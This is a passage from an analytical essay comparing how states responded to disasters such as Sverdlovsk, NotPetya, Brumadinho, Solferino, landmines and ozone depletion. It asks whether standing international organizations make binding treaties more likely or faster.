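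Nobody had the authority to check the Soviet account, and it stood for twelve years. American intelligence agencies never believed it, but some independent scientists did. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that it supported the Soviet version. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Meselson was able to take a team to the city that June.

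Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the first week of April. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government was using to pay compensation. The map placed 60 of the patients in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from a military laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April and hardly ever did so again that month. The team recorded 66 deaths, while Wampler and Blanton give at least 68. Former members of the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

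Sverdlovsk revealed a gap as clearly as Chernobyl did, since the treaty gave other countries no means of finding out what had happened. The parties agreed only to a consultation procedure. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) describes how the 1980 Review Conference accepted the idea of a consultative meeting of experts, and how the 1986 and 1991 conferences worked out the details. A state with a concern sends its request to the three governments that keep the treaty's records, Britain, the United States and Russia, so in a case like Sverdlovsk the suspect would be one of the recipients.

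### The verification protocol

*The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) describes the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations because it thought no international body could verify compliance. The Clinton administration had the same doubts, but thought more openness might deter cheating even if inspectors could not prove anything. By 1994 governments knew about the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes and had just finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. They created an Ad Hoc Group to write a legally binding protocol, which would have included declarations, visits, investigations and an organization to run them.

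The group met from 1995 and decided everything by consensus. In March 2001 its chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a 218-page compromise text to replace a 343-page draft full of disputed passages. On 25 July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected it. In his speech, printed in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said the protocol would not improve verification and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The United States believed no changes to the text could solve this. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the United States proposed ending the negotiating process that December, and that the parties suspended their Review Conference on its last day.

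Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of each agent, which he says would have protected illegal programmes from challenge. It also opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks. When the Americans pointed out that this would have ruled out an investigation of Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation again blamed tainted meat, years after Yeltsin's admission. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign for the right to contest export controls on biological equipment. Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. In May 2001 a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran called on the negotiators to return to the old draft.

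Ward had an interest in clearing his own government, and the record is less one-sided than he suggests. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the talks, counted about fifty countries, nearly all the participants, in favour of finishing them. Some diplomats suspected that a few of these countries endorsed the text only because they expected the Americans to block it. Ward himself notes that radical states had also attacked the chairman's texts for the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, and that those negotiations succeeded after further concessions. Nobody can say whether further concessions would have worked here too. But the documents he cites show that the United States was not the only obstacle.

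### Why chemical weapons have an organization

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons come close to a controlled comparison. Both ban a whole class of weapons, both deal with materials that also have peaceful uses, and most states belong to both, but only the chemical weapons treaty has an organization to implement it.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Convention in force | 1997 | 1975 |
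| Standing organization | OPCW | None; a support unit with a handful of UN staff |
| Declarations | Compulsory | Voluntary in practice |
| Routine inspections | Yes | No |
| Suspected violation | Inspection at short notice on another party's request | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| Decision if consensus fails | Two-thirds majority on matters of substance | None |
| Response to a major incident | Salisbury: binding change to the list of chemicals | Sverdlovsk: voluntary consultation procedure |

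The last row overstates the contrast. The members of the OPCW could respond to Salisbury by adding chemicals to a list, but the biological convention has no list to amend and already covers every agent held for a hostile purpose, including undiscovered ones. After Sverdlovsk, it lacked a right to inspect, which is much harder to write into a treaty than a few more chemicals. Even in the OPCW, no state has ever used the strongest tool available, the right to request a short-notice inspection of another state.

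Mahley gave a technical reason for treating chemical and biological weapons differently. Companies make the main ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, which are easy to recognise because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can visit each plant regularly, and an undeclared one looks suspicious. Almost any sizeable laboratory, however, could make a biological weapon. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Mahley said regular visits would have needed an inspectorate of a size that "no one in the Ad Hoc Group was willing to contemplate". Ward adds that a single room of equipment might be enough for a devastating attack.

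This argument is serious but does not explain everything. The European Union knew the same facts and still wanted a protocol on the chemical model. The technical problem also cannot explain why Russia resisted investigations of outbreaks in particular, because an investigation starts from an event and does not require a list of every laboratory in the country.

History partly explains why the biological weapons convention has no inspections. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that in 1969 President Nixon gave up the American programme to develop biological weapons for offensive use. The United States signed the convention in 1972. Many governments then regarded germs as unreliable weapons and could accept a ban without inspections. They took chemical weapons more seriously and did not conclude a treaty on them until the Cold War was over. Timing alone does not explain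 the difference, because talks on a verification protocol for the biological convention failed even though they took place between 1995 and 2001, in the same favourable period in which the OPCW opened.

### A working group without a disaster

The parties made no further formal attempt at verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. They encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible (CBW Events, 2025), but it did not. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft text. They had scheduled only one more session, for 7–11 December. All the agreement was provisional, because a state that rejects the final document can go back on every paragraph.

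The draft would create two mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference called them a first step towards the institutional framework the convention lacks. He also warned that the process might collapse without agreement. Russia and Iran had objected in recent sessions. The United States was also blocking some passages, including one on who may pay into a fund for developing countries. The chairman tried to add urgency by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses.

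The group has agreed mainly to hold more talks on verification. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus that the next Review Conference, in 2027, should set up a new group on the subject. Delegates disagreed over whether that group should discuss "possible legally-binding measures". Some objected to the word "possible" because they think voluntary verification does not work. If the final session succeeds, nearly half a century after Sverdlovsk, the parties will have advisers and another negotiating forum but no inspectors.

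### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, destructive software later named NotPetya spread from Ukraine. The attackers had hidden it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, but paying did not restore the files. NotPetya shut down computers at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other firms. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

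Several organizations had a partial mandate. The International Telecommunication Union deals with telecommunications networks, Interpol helps police forces work together, and the Council of Europe has had a convention on cybercrime since 2001. None could investigate attacks by governments or write binding rules on them. Temporary groups of experts at the UN handled that subject. In 2015, one group wrote eleven voluntary norms, under which states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. The members of its successor could not agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks, and the group broke up without a consensus report a few days before NotPetya struck.

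In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies jointly blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. Russia denied responsibility. The United States imposed sanctions the next month, and the EU followed in July 2020 with its first sanctions over cyberattacks. These measures punish particular people and agencies but create no rule for other states. In March 2021 all UN members endorsed a report that reaffirmed the voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. In July 2025 they agreed to replace the UN's temporary working groups on the subject with a permanent forum, which works by consensus and cannot impose binding rules.

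Stronger proposals did exist. In February 2017 Microsoft had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and an independent organization to investigate attacks and name those responsible. Russia had circulated a draft treaty on information security as early as 2011. Western governments answered that existing international law was enough, and worried that a new treaty would help authoritarian states control online speech. They also had their own cyber weapons, and NotPetya spread partly through a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency.

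The UN adopted a binding treaty on a neighbouring subject, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, but it was not a late result of NotPetya. Russia had wanted a global alternative to the Council of Europe's convention for years before the attack, and it sponsored the 2019 resolution that started the negotiations. The treaty requires states to criminalise acts such as hacking and online fraud and to share electronic evidence. It does not restrict what a state's own armed forces may do to another country's computers. Russia, the treaty's main promoter, therefore had little to fear from it, even though several governments held Russia responsible for NotPetya. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

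### Brumadinho

Mining companies store tailings, the wet waste left after extracting metal, behind dams. On 25 January 2019 a tailings dam collapsed at an iron mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, and the mud killed 270 people, many of them workers in the mine's canteen and offices. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. An auditing firm had certified the dam as stable only months before.

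No international organization regulates tailings dams. The ILO has a convention on safety in mines, UNECE has published guidelines on tailings, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) can study the problem and give advice. After the collapse, UNEP, the International Council on Mining and Metals (an association of large mining companies) and a network of investors commissioned a new standard. An independent chairman and a panel of experts drafted it, and the three sponsors published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020, 18 months after the disaster.

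The standard's 77 requirements cover the design and monitoring of dams, independent reviews, emergency plans and the duty to name a responsible executive. The association's members promised to apply it to their most dangerous dams by August 2023 and to the rest by August 2025. Investors can put pressure on companies that don't apply it. But the standard places no legal obligation on any government, and many mining companies do not belong to the association. The standard also does not forbid the type of dam that failed at Brumadinho, which builders raise in stages on top of the waste. Brazil banned that type under its own law.

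No government seems to have pressed for a global treaty on tailings after Brumadinho. The mud stayed within Brazil, so only Brazil needed new law. By contrast, in January 2000 a tailings dam at Baia Mare in Romania released cyanide into rivers that flow through Hungary and Serbia, where it poisoned fish and drinking water. The EU cited that spill as one of its reasons for adopting a binding directive on mining waste in 2006.

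### Did states want binding rules?

The table counts months from each disaster to adoption, rounded to the nearest month.

| Disaster | Result | Months to adoption | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Consultation procedure, first version | 12 | None |
| Bhopal | European directive, first amendment | 28 | 12 |
| Bhopal | ILO Convention 174 | 103 | About 20 |
| Sandoz | Rhine Action Programme | 11 | None |
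| Sandoz | European directive, second amendment | 25 | 12 |
| Sandoz | UNECE convention | 65 | About 40 parties |
| NotPetya | UN report reaffirming voluntary norms | 44 | None |
| Brumadinho | Industry standard | 18 | None |

The only binding rules adopted within five years came from the European Community, a standing organization with the power to legislate. Taken alone, this supports the view that an organization is needed to turn disasters into law. But governments may have chosen not to create organizations in these fields because they did not want binding rules. In that case, their reluctance would explain both the missing organizations and the missing rules. How governments responded when offered a binding rule, or a body to make one, can help show which explanation is right.

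Biological weapons fit the rival explanation best. States had a complete draft that provided for an organization, and several refused it for reasons unrelated to the lack of a negotiating forum. On cyberattacks, western governments declined a treaty and Russia favoured one that suited its purposes. In the chemical industry, the ILO offered every member a finished convention, and nearly nine in ten have not ratified it. Brumadinho does little to test this explanation because nobody asked governments to accept binding rules. States can also create a body and keep it weak, as they have with space debris and bank failures, where the UN's outer space committee and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision issue mainly soft law.

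Still, states were willing to accept some binding rules. In 1972 they agreed to a total ban on biological weapons, though some of them later refused inspection. Mahley insisted that his government supported the OPCW and the IAEA, so its objection was to this particular scheme. If the Acronym Institute's count is roughly right, most governments at the protocol talks were willing to go ahead in 2001. They could not do so within that group because it required consensus.

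The rival reading also does not easily explain the Novichok decision. If a state's unwillingness were enough to prevent a rule, Russia's opposition would have made the western proposal fail, as the protocol had failed. But the other parties to the chemical treaty could have outvoted Russia, whereas it had kept its power to block agreement on biological weapons.

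## Have disasters led to treaties without a standing organization?

Three treaties took effect although no organization had the power to adopt them: the Geneva Convention of 1864 on wounded soldiers, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer and the Mine Ban Convention of 1997. They are evidence against the idea that states need a standing organization to turn a disaster into binding rules. The first SOLAS convention fits that idea better, since an ad hoc conference adopted it after the Titanic sank and it never took effect.

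### A private committee in Geneva

On 24 June 1859 French and Piedmontese troops fought the Austrians at Solferino in northern Italy. The battle left 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded. The French army had four veterinarians for every 1,000 horses but only one doctor for every 1,000 men, and it took six days to remove some 10,000 wounded from the field. These figures come from *Birth of an idea* (Bugnion, 2012), a history by a former director of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

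Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman, had travelled there to see Napoleon III about his indebted company in Algeria. He spent three days nursing the wounded, and in November 1862 he published a book about the experience, which he sent to monarchs, ministers and generals. He proposed that each country set up a volunteer relief society, and that states agree on a principle to protect these volunteers. But he had no plan for achieving either until Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a local charity, supplied one. In February 1863 the charity appointed Dunant, Moynier and three others to write a paper for a welfare congress in Berlin. At their first meeting the five declared themselves a permanent international committee, which went well beyond what the charity had asked.

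The Berlin congress fell through, so the committee held its own conference in Geneva that October. Of the 36 people who attended, 18 represented 14 governments. The committee wanted to discuss only relief societies, because Moynier thought governments would never agree to treat army medical staff as neutral. But Dunant had already added neutrality to the invitation without asking his colleagues, and a Dutch army doctor insisted on discussing it. The government delegates cared about this subject most, since many of them were military doctors and knew how many of their colleagues died in battle. The conference had no power to bind anyone, but the committee learned there that governments were more open to neutrality than it had assumed.

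A private committee could not summon states to a treaty conference. Dunant wanted France to call the conference, while his colleagues preferred Switzerland. The French foreign ministry replied that diplomatic custom required the host country to send the invitations, and promised its support. On 6 June 1864 the Swiss government invited all the governments of Europe, the United States, Brazil and Mexico, and enclosed a draft treaty by Moynier and General Dufour, another member of the committee.

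Delegates from sixteen states agreed on a convention in two weeks. Their only serious dispute was over volunteer nurses, whom the French delegates had no authority to mention in a treaty. The delegates left the nurses out of the text and counted them as part of the army medical service. The convention, signed on 22 August 1864, protected field hospitals and their staff, required armies to care for the wounded of either side, and introduced the red cross as a common emblem. According to the ICRC's *From the battle of Solferino* (2004), ten states had ratified it by the end of the year.

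The committee therefore provided the experts and the draft, and Switzerland provided the authority to call a meeting. Bugnion says the five committee members had never heard that generals had often agreed before a battle to spare each other's hospitals. A German doctor later listed 291 such treaties, the latest from 1800, and a standing organization would probably have kept a record of them.

The convention also had no procedure for changing its rules. In 1868 a second conference wrote additional articles, mainly on war at sea, which never came into force, and states first revised the convention in 1906. The committee had expected to dissolve once the treaty existed. It survived because France and the German states went to war in 1870 and their relief societies needed a neutral go-between, and it grew into a standing organization only after the treaty was in place.

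### A ban outside the disarmament forums

Anti-personnel mines did their damage gradually, so no single disaster led to the Mine Ban Convention. Lawson (1997), a Canadian foreign ministry official who worked on the treaty, writes that by the early 1990s mines were killing or injuring up to 25,000 people a year. ICRC surgeons and aid workers warned about the harm, and in 1992 six groups formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

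States already had two places to negotiate over anti-personnel mines, both of which worked by consensus. One was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose parties meet to review it. The other was the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva. When the CCW parties finished a review in May 1996, more than 40 states wanted a total ban on the mines, but the meeting could agree only on tighter restrictions. Canada announced that it would invite the states that favoured a ban to Ottawa.

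At the end of the Ottawa meeting, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not warned them, and only about 50 publicly supported a ban at the time. The table follows *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* by Maslen and Herby (1998), who attended the final negotiations for the ICRC, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*.

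| Date | Place | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa | 50 states take part; Axworthy sets the deadline |
| November 1996 | – | Austria circulates a first draft |
| 12–14 February 1997 | Vienna | 111 governments discuss the text |
| 24–25 April | Bonn | 121 governments discuss verification |
| 24–27 June | Brussels | 97 states sign a declaration backing a comprehensive ban |
| 1–18 September | Oslo | Conference negotiates and adopts the convention |
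| 3–4 December | Ottawa | Signing begins; 121 governments sign |
| 1 March 1999 | – | Entry into force, six months after the fortieth ratification |

All five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have preferred to deal with landmines in the Conference on Disarmament. Russia and China rejected a ban altogether, while the United States, Britain and France accepted the idea in principle but criticised Canada's method. Lawson points out that because the Conference needs consensus, negotiations on a ban could have moved only as fast as the state most opposed to it allowed. Britain and France joined the Ottawa process after elections in 1997 brought in new governments.

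The organizers used two rules to keep states opposed to a ban from blocking it. The rules at Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and only states that had formally supported the Brussels declaration could vote. Other states attended as observers.

This mattered when the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea and one for anti-personnel mines packed with anti-tank mines. The Acronym Institute reports that the Canadian prime minister telephoned President Clinton about dropping every American demand except a long delay. Campaigners and the strictest governments denounced the idea. The conference refused the exceptions and finished early, and the United States did not sign.

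Austria wrote three successive drafts of the landmine treaty, borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the recent, disappointing CCW talks. Five governments each hosted a meeting, and the ICRC and the campaigners provided expertise and public pressure. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly had voted by more than 150 to none to urge states to negotiate a ban, but the resolution gave nobody the power to adopt one. Diplomats adopted the text less than a year after Axworthy's speech.

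The standing forums were an obstacle to banning mines, and later to banning cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2011) describes how the Ottawa process became the model for a separate treaty banning cluster munitions, while CCW talks on the same weapons failed. The CCW did adopt binding restrictions on mines in May 1996. They are weaker than the Ottawa ban, but the main military powers (the United States, Russia, China and India) later accepted them. None of the four has joined the ban.

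The ban still lacks those powers. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the treaty now binds 162 states, and Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counted 35 outside it in November 2026. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. A withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is at war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch, a founder of the campaign for the ban, considers the suspension unlawful. A standing organization probably would not have kept these governments in, given how close they are to Russia and that the United States left even WHO, which is itself a standing organization.

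### The ozone layer before the hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above Antarctica had fallen by about 40%, a loss soon known as the ozone hole. Governments adopted a protocol on CFCs 28 months later.

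The negotiations began before the British report of the hole. States had adopted a framework convention, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, two months earlier, in March 1985. It committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts, because they could not agree on any. The same conference asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to continue talks on a protocol, with a target date of 1987.

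UNEP, which the UN General Assembly created in 1972, was a standing organization with a secretariat and a Governing Council of elected states, but it could not make binding rules. The ozone case can therefore test only whether the organization needs rule-making power, not whether states can make treaties without any organization.

UNEP had been working on ozone depletion for ten years when states signed the Montreal Protocol. Kummer Peiry (2021), in *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations*, traces this work to 1977, when UNEP brought experts together to agree on a plan of action. UNEP then set up a committee where countries with large research programmes, the World Meteorological Organization and WHO shared their findings. In 1981 a UNEP programme on environmental law made the ozone layer one of its three priorities. UNEP's Governing Council opened the negotiations, its secretariat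 supplied drafts, and any government could join the working group.

It is hard to say how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. When delegates met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the strongest measurements from research flights came out just after the signing. The hole surely alarmed the public. But the American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had already said in 1986 that it would support international limits, which removed one source of opposition.

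The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. It needed ratification by 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

### Stricter limits without new ratifications

The negotiators of the *Montreal Protocol* expected the science to change, so they included a fast procedure for changing its limits. Under Article 2, paragraph 9, parties may make "adjustments" to the size and timing of cuts in substances the treaty already controls, based on regular scientific, technical and economic assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties first try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The new limits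 bind all parties six months after the depositary notifies them, unless the decision sets another date.

This goes further than tacit acceptance, because a party that loses the vote cannot opt out of the change by objecting and must either comply or leave the treaty.

Because the power to make adjustments is so strong, the voting rule protects large groups of states. At first an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favor had to account for at least half of all the parties' total consumption. The 1990 amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of all others, as UNEP's text of it shows. If 110 developing and 40 other countries vote, a proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the others, so 20 of the others could block it.

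Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Parties have sometimes adopted both at the same meeting, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two procedures. The table gives the time from adoption to entry into force, to the nearest month. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records the London adjustments.

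| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 | 19 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 | 26 |

The parties chose part of this delay, since each amendment set the earliest date it could take effect. But all three missed that date because too few states had ratified in time. The amendments also covered new subjects, so governments may have needed more persuading. Even so, the same states with the same secretariat got rules into force roughly two to three times as fast when they did not have to wait for ratifications.

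The parties made large changes this way. In London they turned the promise to halve CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. No parliament had to ratify either change, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments were binding on all parties.

### Organizations or preparation?

The table shows who supplied the things that a standing organization with rule-making power would normally provide.

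| | Geneva Convention | Mine Ban Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | No existing one; the Swiss invitation set the subject | No legal one; supporters set the aim in Brussels | UNEP's Governing Council and the 1985 conference |
| Experts and drafts | The Geneva committee and army doctors | Austria, the ICRC and campaigners | UNEP's secretariat and scientific committee |
| Membership and meetings | States that Switzerland invited | States that supported a ban, with five hosts | UNEP's open working group, later a regular meeting of parties |
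| Procedure for changing rules | None | Amendments that bind only states that accept them | Adjustments that bind all parties |

Two of these treaties came about without an organization in charge, and the third came about under one that could not make rules. A binding treaty therefore does not require a standing organization. But in all three cases, somebody had gathered evidence, written a draft and found out what governments would accept before the final conference opened. The evidence better fits the claim that disasters produce binding rules mainly where somebody has done this preparation.

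That version also has a weakness, because anyone who looks back at a successful treaty will find some preparation behind it. The failed protocol on biological weapons is a useful check, because its negotiators were well prepared and still reached no agreement. Preparation cannot replace willing governments, and it achieves little under a rule that lets one unwilling government block the rest. The organizers of the mine ban therefore gathered willing governments and chose a voting rule that denied any single one a veto.

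Organizations still seem to have an advantage in speed because they can prepare before a disaster happens, as the IAEA did before Chernobyl. Dunant and Moynier began only after Solferino, and their treaty came more than five years after the battle. Negotiators agreed on the mine ban less than a year after Axworthy's challenge, but Austria's draft drew on years of work in the forums its supporters had left.

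The difference is larger when states need to update an existing treaty. States took 42 years to revise the Geneva Convention, which had no procedure for changing its rules. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, who had regular meetings, a secretariat and the power to adjust its limits, tightened them less than three years after signing.

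## Is it the organization that makes the difference?

The treaties on wounded soldiers, landmines and the ozone layer show that states can make binding rules without an organization that has the power to adopt them. An organization may still make such rules more likely or lead to them sooner. Nobody can observe what governments would have done after Chernobyl without the IAEA, or after Bhopal with an international agency for chemical plants. The argument that organizations make a difference therefore depends on theory, a few statistical studies of related questions, and comparisons between disasters.

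### Why states use an organization they already have

In *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) identify centralization and independence as the two properties that make formal organizations useful to governments. Centralization means that a permanent structure and staff handle the states' joint business. Independence means that the organization can act with some autonomy from any single state, so a government may accept an invitation, a draft or a laboratory result that it would reject from a rival state.

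The IAEA's independence from any one government probably mattered after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union might have stayed away from a conference called by a western government, and western governments might not have trusted one called by Moscow. Both sides already belonged to the IAEA. Most other bodies were poor substitutes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did not include the Soviet Union, a veto could block action by the UN Security Council, the General Assembly had no nuclear experts, and the UN's disaster relief office dealt with aid.

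UNECE was a more plausible alternative. It had members from both blocs and had produced a treaty on air pollution in 1979. But after the Sandoz fire, its members took more than five years to adopt a convention on industrial accidents. Without the IAEA, governments might well have agreed on a duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents, though probably not in five months. Martin and Simmons (1998) note in *Theories and Empirical Studies of International Institutions* that early research on the UN's influence relied on "little more than informed counterfactual reasoning", and this guess does too.

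Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, explain why governments seldom begin by creating a new body. Standard theories assume that governments compare every possible arrangement and choose the best. Jupille and his co-authors assume instead that governments have limited knowledge and settle for the first arrangement that is good enough. Governments therefore consider four options in order:

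1. They use the organization that everyone already associates with the problem. A new virus such as SARS goes to WHO.
2. If several organizations could handle it, they select one, as when a North American trade dispute could go to either a regional body or the World Trade Organization (WTO).
3. If none fits well enough, they change the basic rules of an existing one.
4. If that fails too, they create a new one.

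States rarely create a new international body, and doing so is usually slow. By the middle of the nineteenth century, merchants in Egypt were calling for a way to settle international trade disputes, but courts to settle them did not open until 1876. States are most likely to create a body after a major crisis or the collapse of an older order, as they did after the Second World War.

Shipping disasters and the campaign against landmines fit this sequence fairly well. After the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, Britain used IMO's existing procedure, which members had changed in 1974 after years of failed amendments. Governments that wanted to ban landmines first tried the forums they had and left only when the result fell short.

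Jupille, Mattli and Snidal's *Conclusion* (2013), the last chapter of the same book, adds that states agreed relatively quickly when they could not foresee how strongly a new arrangement would later favour some of them over others, and that they fought over changes to it afterwards. This may help explain why the Pandemic Agreement has been so slow, since every government knew by the time negotiations began which countries had received the first vaccines.

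The theory only partly answers the question about disasters, because Jupille and colleagues take for granted that states have reasons to cooperate and examine how they do it. The theory can explain why governments took Fukushima to the IAEA, but not why they chose voluntary measures there over a treaty. The evidence also comes from trade, where states negotiate constantly but seldom because of a disaster.

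### Conditions other than an organization

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone also has to push the solution while the opportunity lasts, as Britain did at IMO and Canada did on landmines. In this account, a disaster supplies the problem. An organization may have a solution ready, but it has much less control over the politics.

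Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggest a more detailed list of five conditions:

- an established body with experts and the standing to call governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a technical or legal solution that states can adopt quickly

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad, and the United States could correct the faults it exposed through its own regulator. COVID-19 spread everywhere, but governments argued about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and the argument deepened the mistrust between the United States and China. After Chernobyl, nobody could seriously dispute where the radioactive material had come from.

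The list explains other disasters less well. The Salisbury poisoning did little harm outside Britain but still led to a change in the Chemical Weapons Convention. NotPetya damaged companies in many countries, and several governments agreed on who was responsible, but no binding rule on such attacks followed. The conditions also overlap, since an organization may provide the evidence and the solution.

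Political incentives are the hardest condition to test. If the only sign that governments wanted to cooperate is that they later adopted a rule, the condition explains nothing. A fair test would record their positions beforehand, for example from votes and speeches. The four cases are also well documented and among the most cited in debates about AI policy, which makes them convenient to study but not representative. The five conditions work best as a checklist and cannot predict what will follow the next disaster.

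### What the statistics measure

The closest evidence on speed comes from research on how long treaty negotiations last. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced data on 170 negotiations, including how long each took, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that negotiations were shorter when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, except on security, where they were longer.

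This evidence supports the view that organizations make the difference in fields such as shipping and health, but counts against it in arms control. The evidence does not prove that the proposals caused the difference. Organizations may make the first proposal mainly on subjects where governments are already close to agreement, and security talks may be longest where states trust each other least. A sample of agreements also leaves out negotiations that never produced one, such as those on verifying the ban on biological weapons.

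A treaty's content also affects how long it takes to negotiate. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements from several fields, those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with a short expected life. Other researchers have linked the length of talks to the number of states, the depth of their commitments and worries about carrying them out. Any estimate of an organization's effect would have to account for all of these factors.

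Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, searched the websites of 75 organizations for activity between March and June 2020 and scored each organization's response to the pandemic from 0 to 5. Organizations that did nothing scored 0, those that only issued statements scored 1, and those that took on new tasks or introduced new instruments, such as funds or databases, scored 4 or 5.

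| Response in the first wave | Organizations |
|---|---|
| None, or statements only | 22 |
| Existing tasks and instruments | 35 |
| New tasks or new instruments | 18 |

Organizations with large secretariats were more likely to expand, as were general-purpose organizations. A mandate in a badly affected field, such as health, trade or border management, made no detectable difference. The WTO, for example, did little beyond updating its trade statistics. In a summary for the LSE COVID-19 blog, the two researchers wrote that the capacity to respond made the difference and that formal authority had mattered little. The article does, however, find some evidence that a secretariat's power to propose policies helped.

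These results suggest that an organization's staff may matter more than the wording of its mandate. But a large secretariat also has more people to update its website, so the method may exaggerate the effect of size. Also, a new fund or database is not a binding rule. Debre and Dijkstra treat the months to June 2020 as the brief period in which organizations could change course, but WHO's members did not adopt their main amendments to the Health Regulations until 2024.

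None of these studies measures whether a standing organization makes binding rules more likely, or quicker, after a disaster. To test this, researchers would choose disasters by the damage they caused, before looking at the response. They would then compare fields with and without an organization, allowing for how far the harm spread and what a rule would cost.

### Do organizations only reflect agreement?

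If governments create an organization only where their interests already agree, they would probably have accepted new rules in that field anyway. This rival explanation treats institutions only as something states choose for their own purposes. Martin and Simmons argue that researchers should also treat them as something that later limits what states do.

The record does not support the strictest form of the objection, that organizations exist only where states are already willing to accept binding rules. The IAEA's founders did not give it a mandate to write treaties on accidents, and its members refused to go beyond voluntary guidelines until Chernobyl. IMO's founding convention took ten years to enter into force, which suggests that states were not eager to agree. Organizations also outlast the conditions in which states created them, and they deal with problems their founders never considered,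 such as ro-ro ferries and missing jets.

International organizations can also change what a government finds acceptable. Martin and Simmons cite an early study of Dutch decolonization policy by Whitney Perkins, who found that when the Netherlands defied the UN Security Council, outside monitors and domestic critics together pressed the government to live up to the principles it had accepted. Russia's change of position on Novichoks, in an organization where other members could have outvoted it, may be a more recent example.

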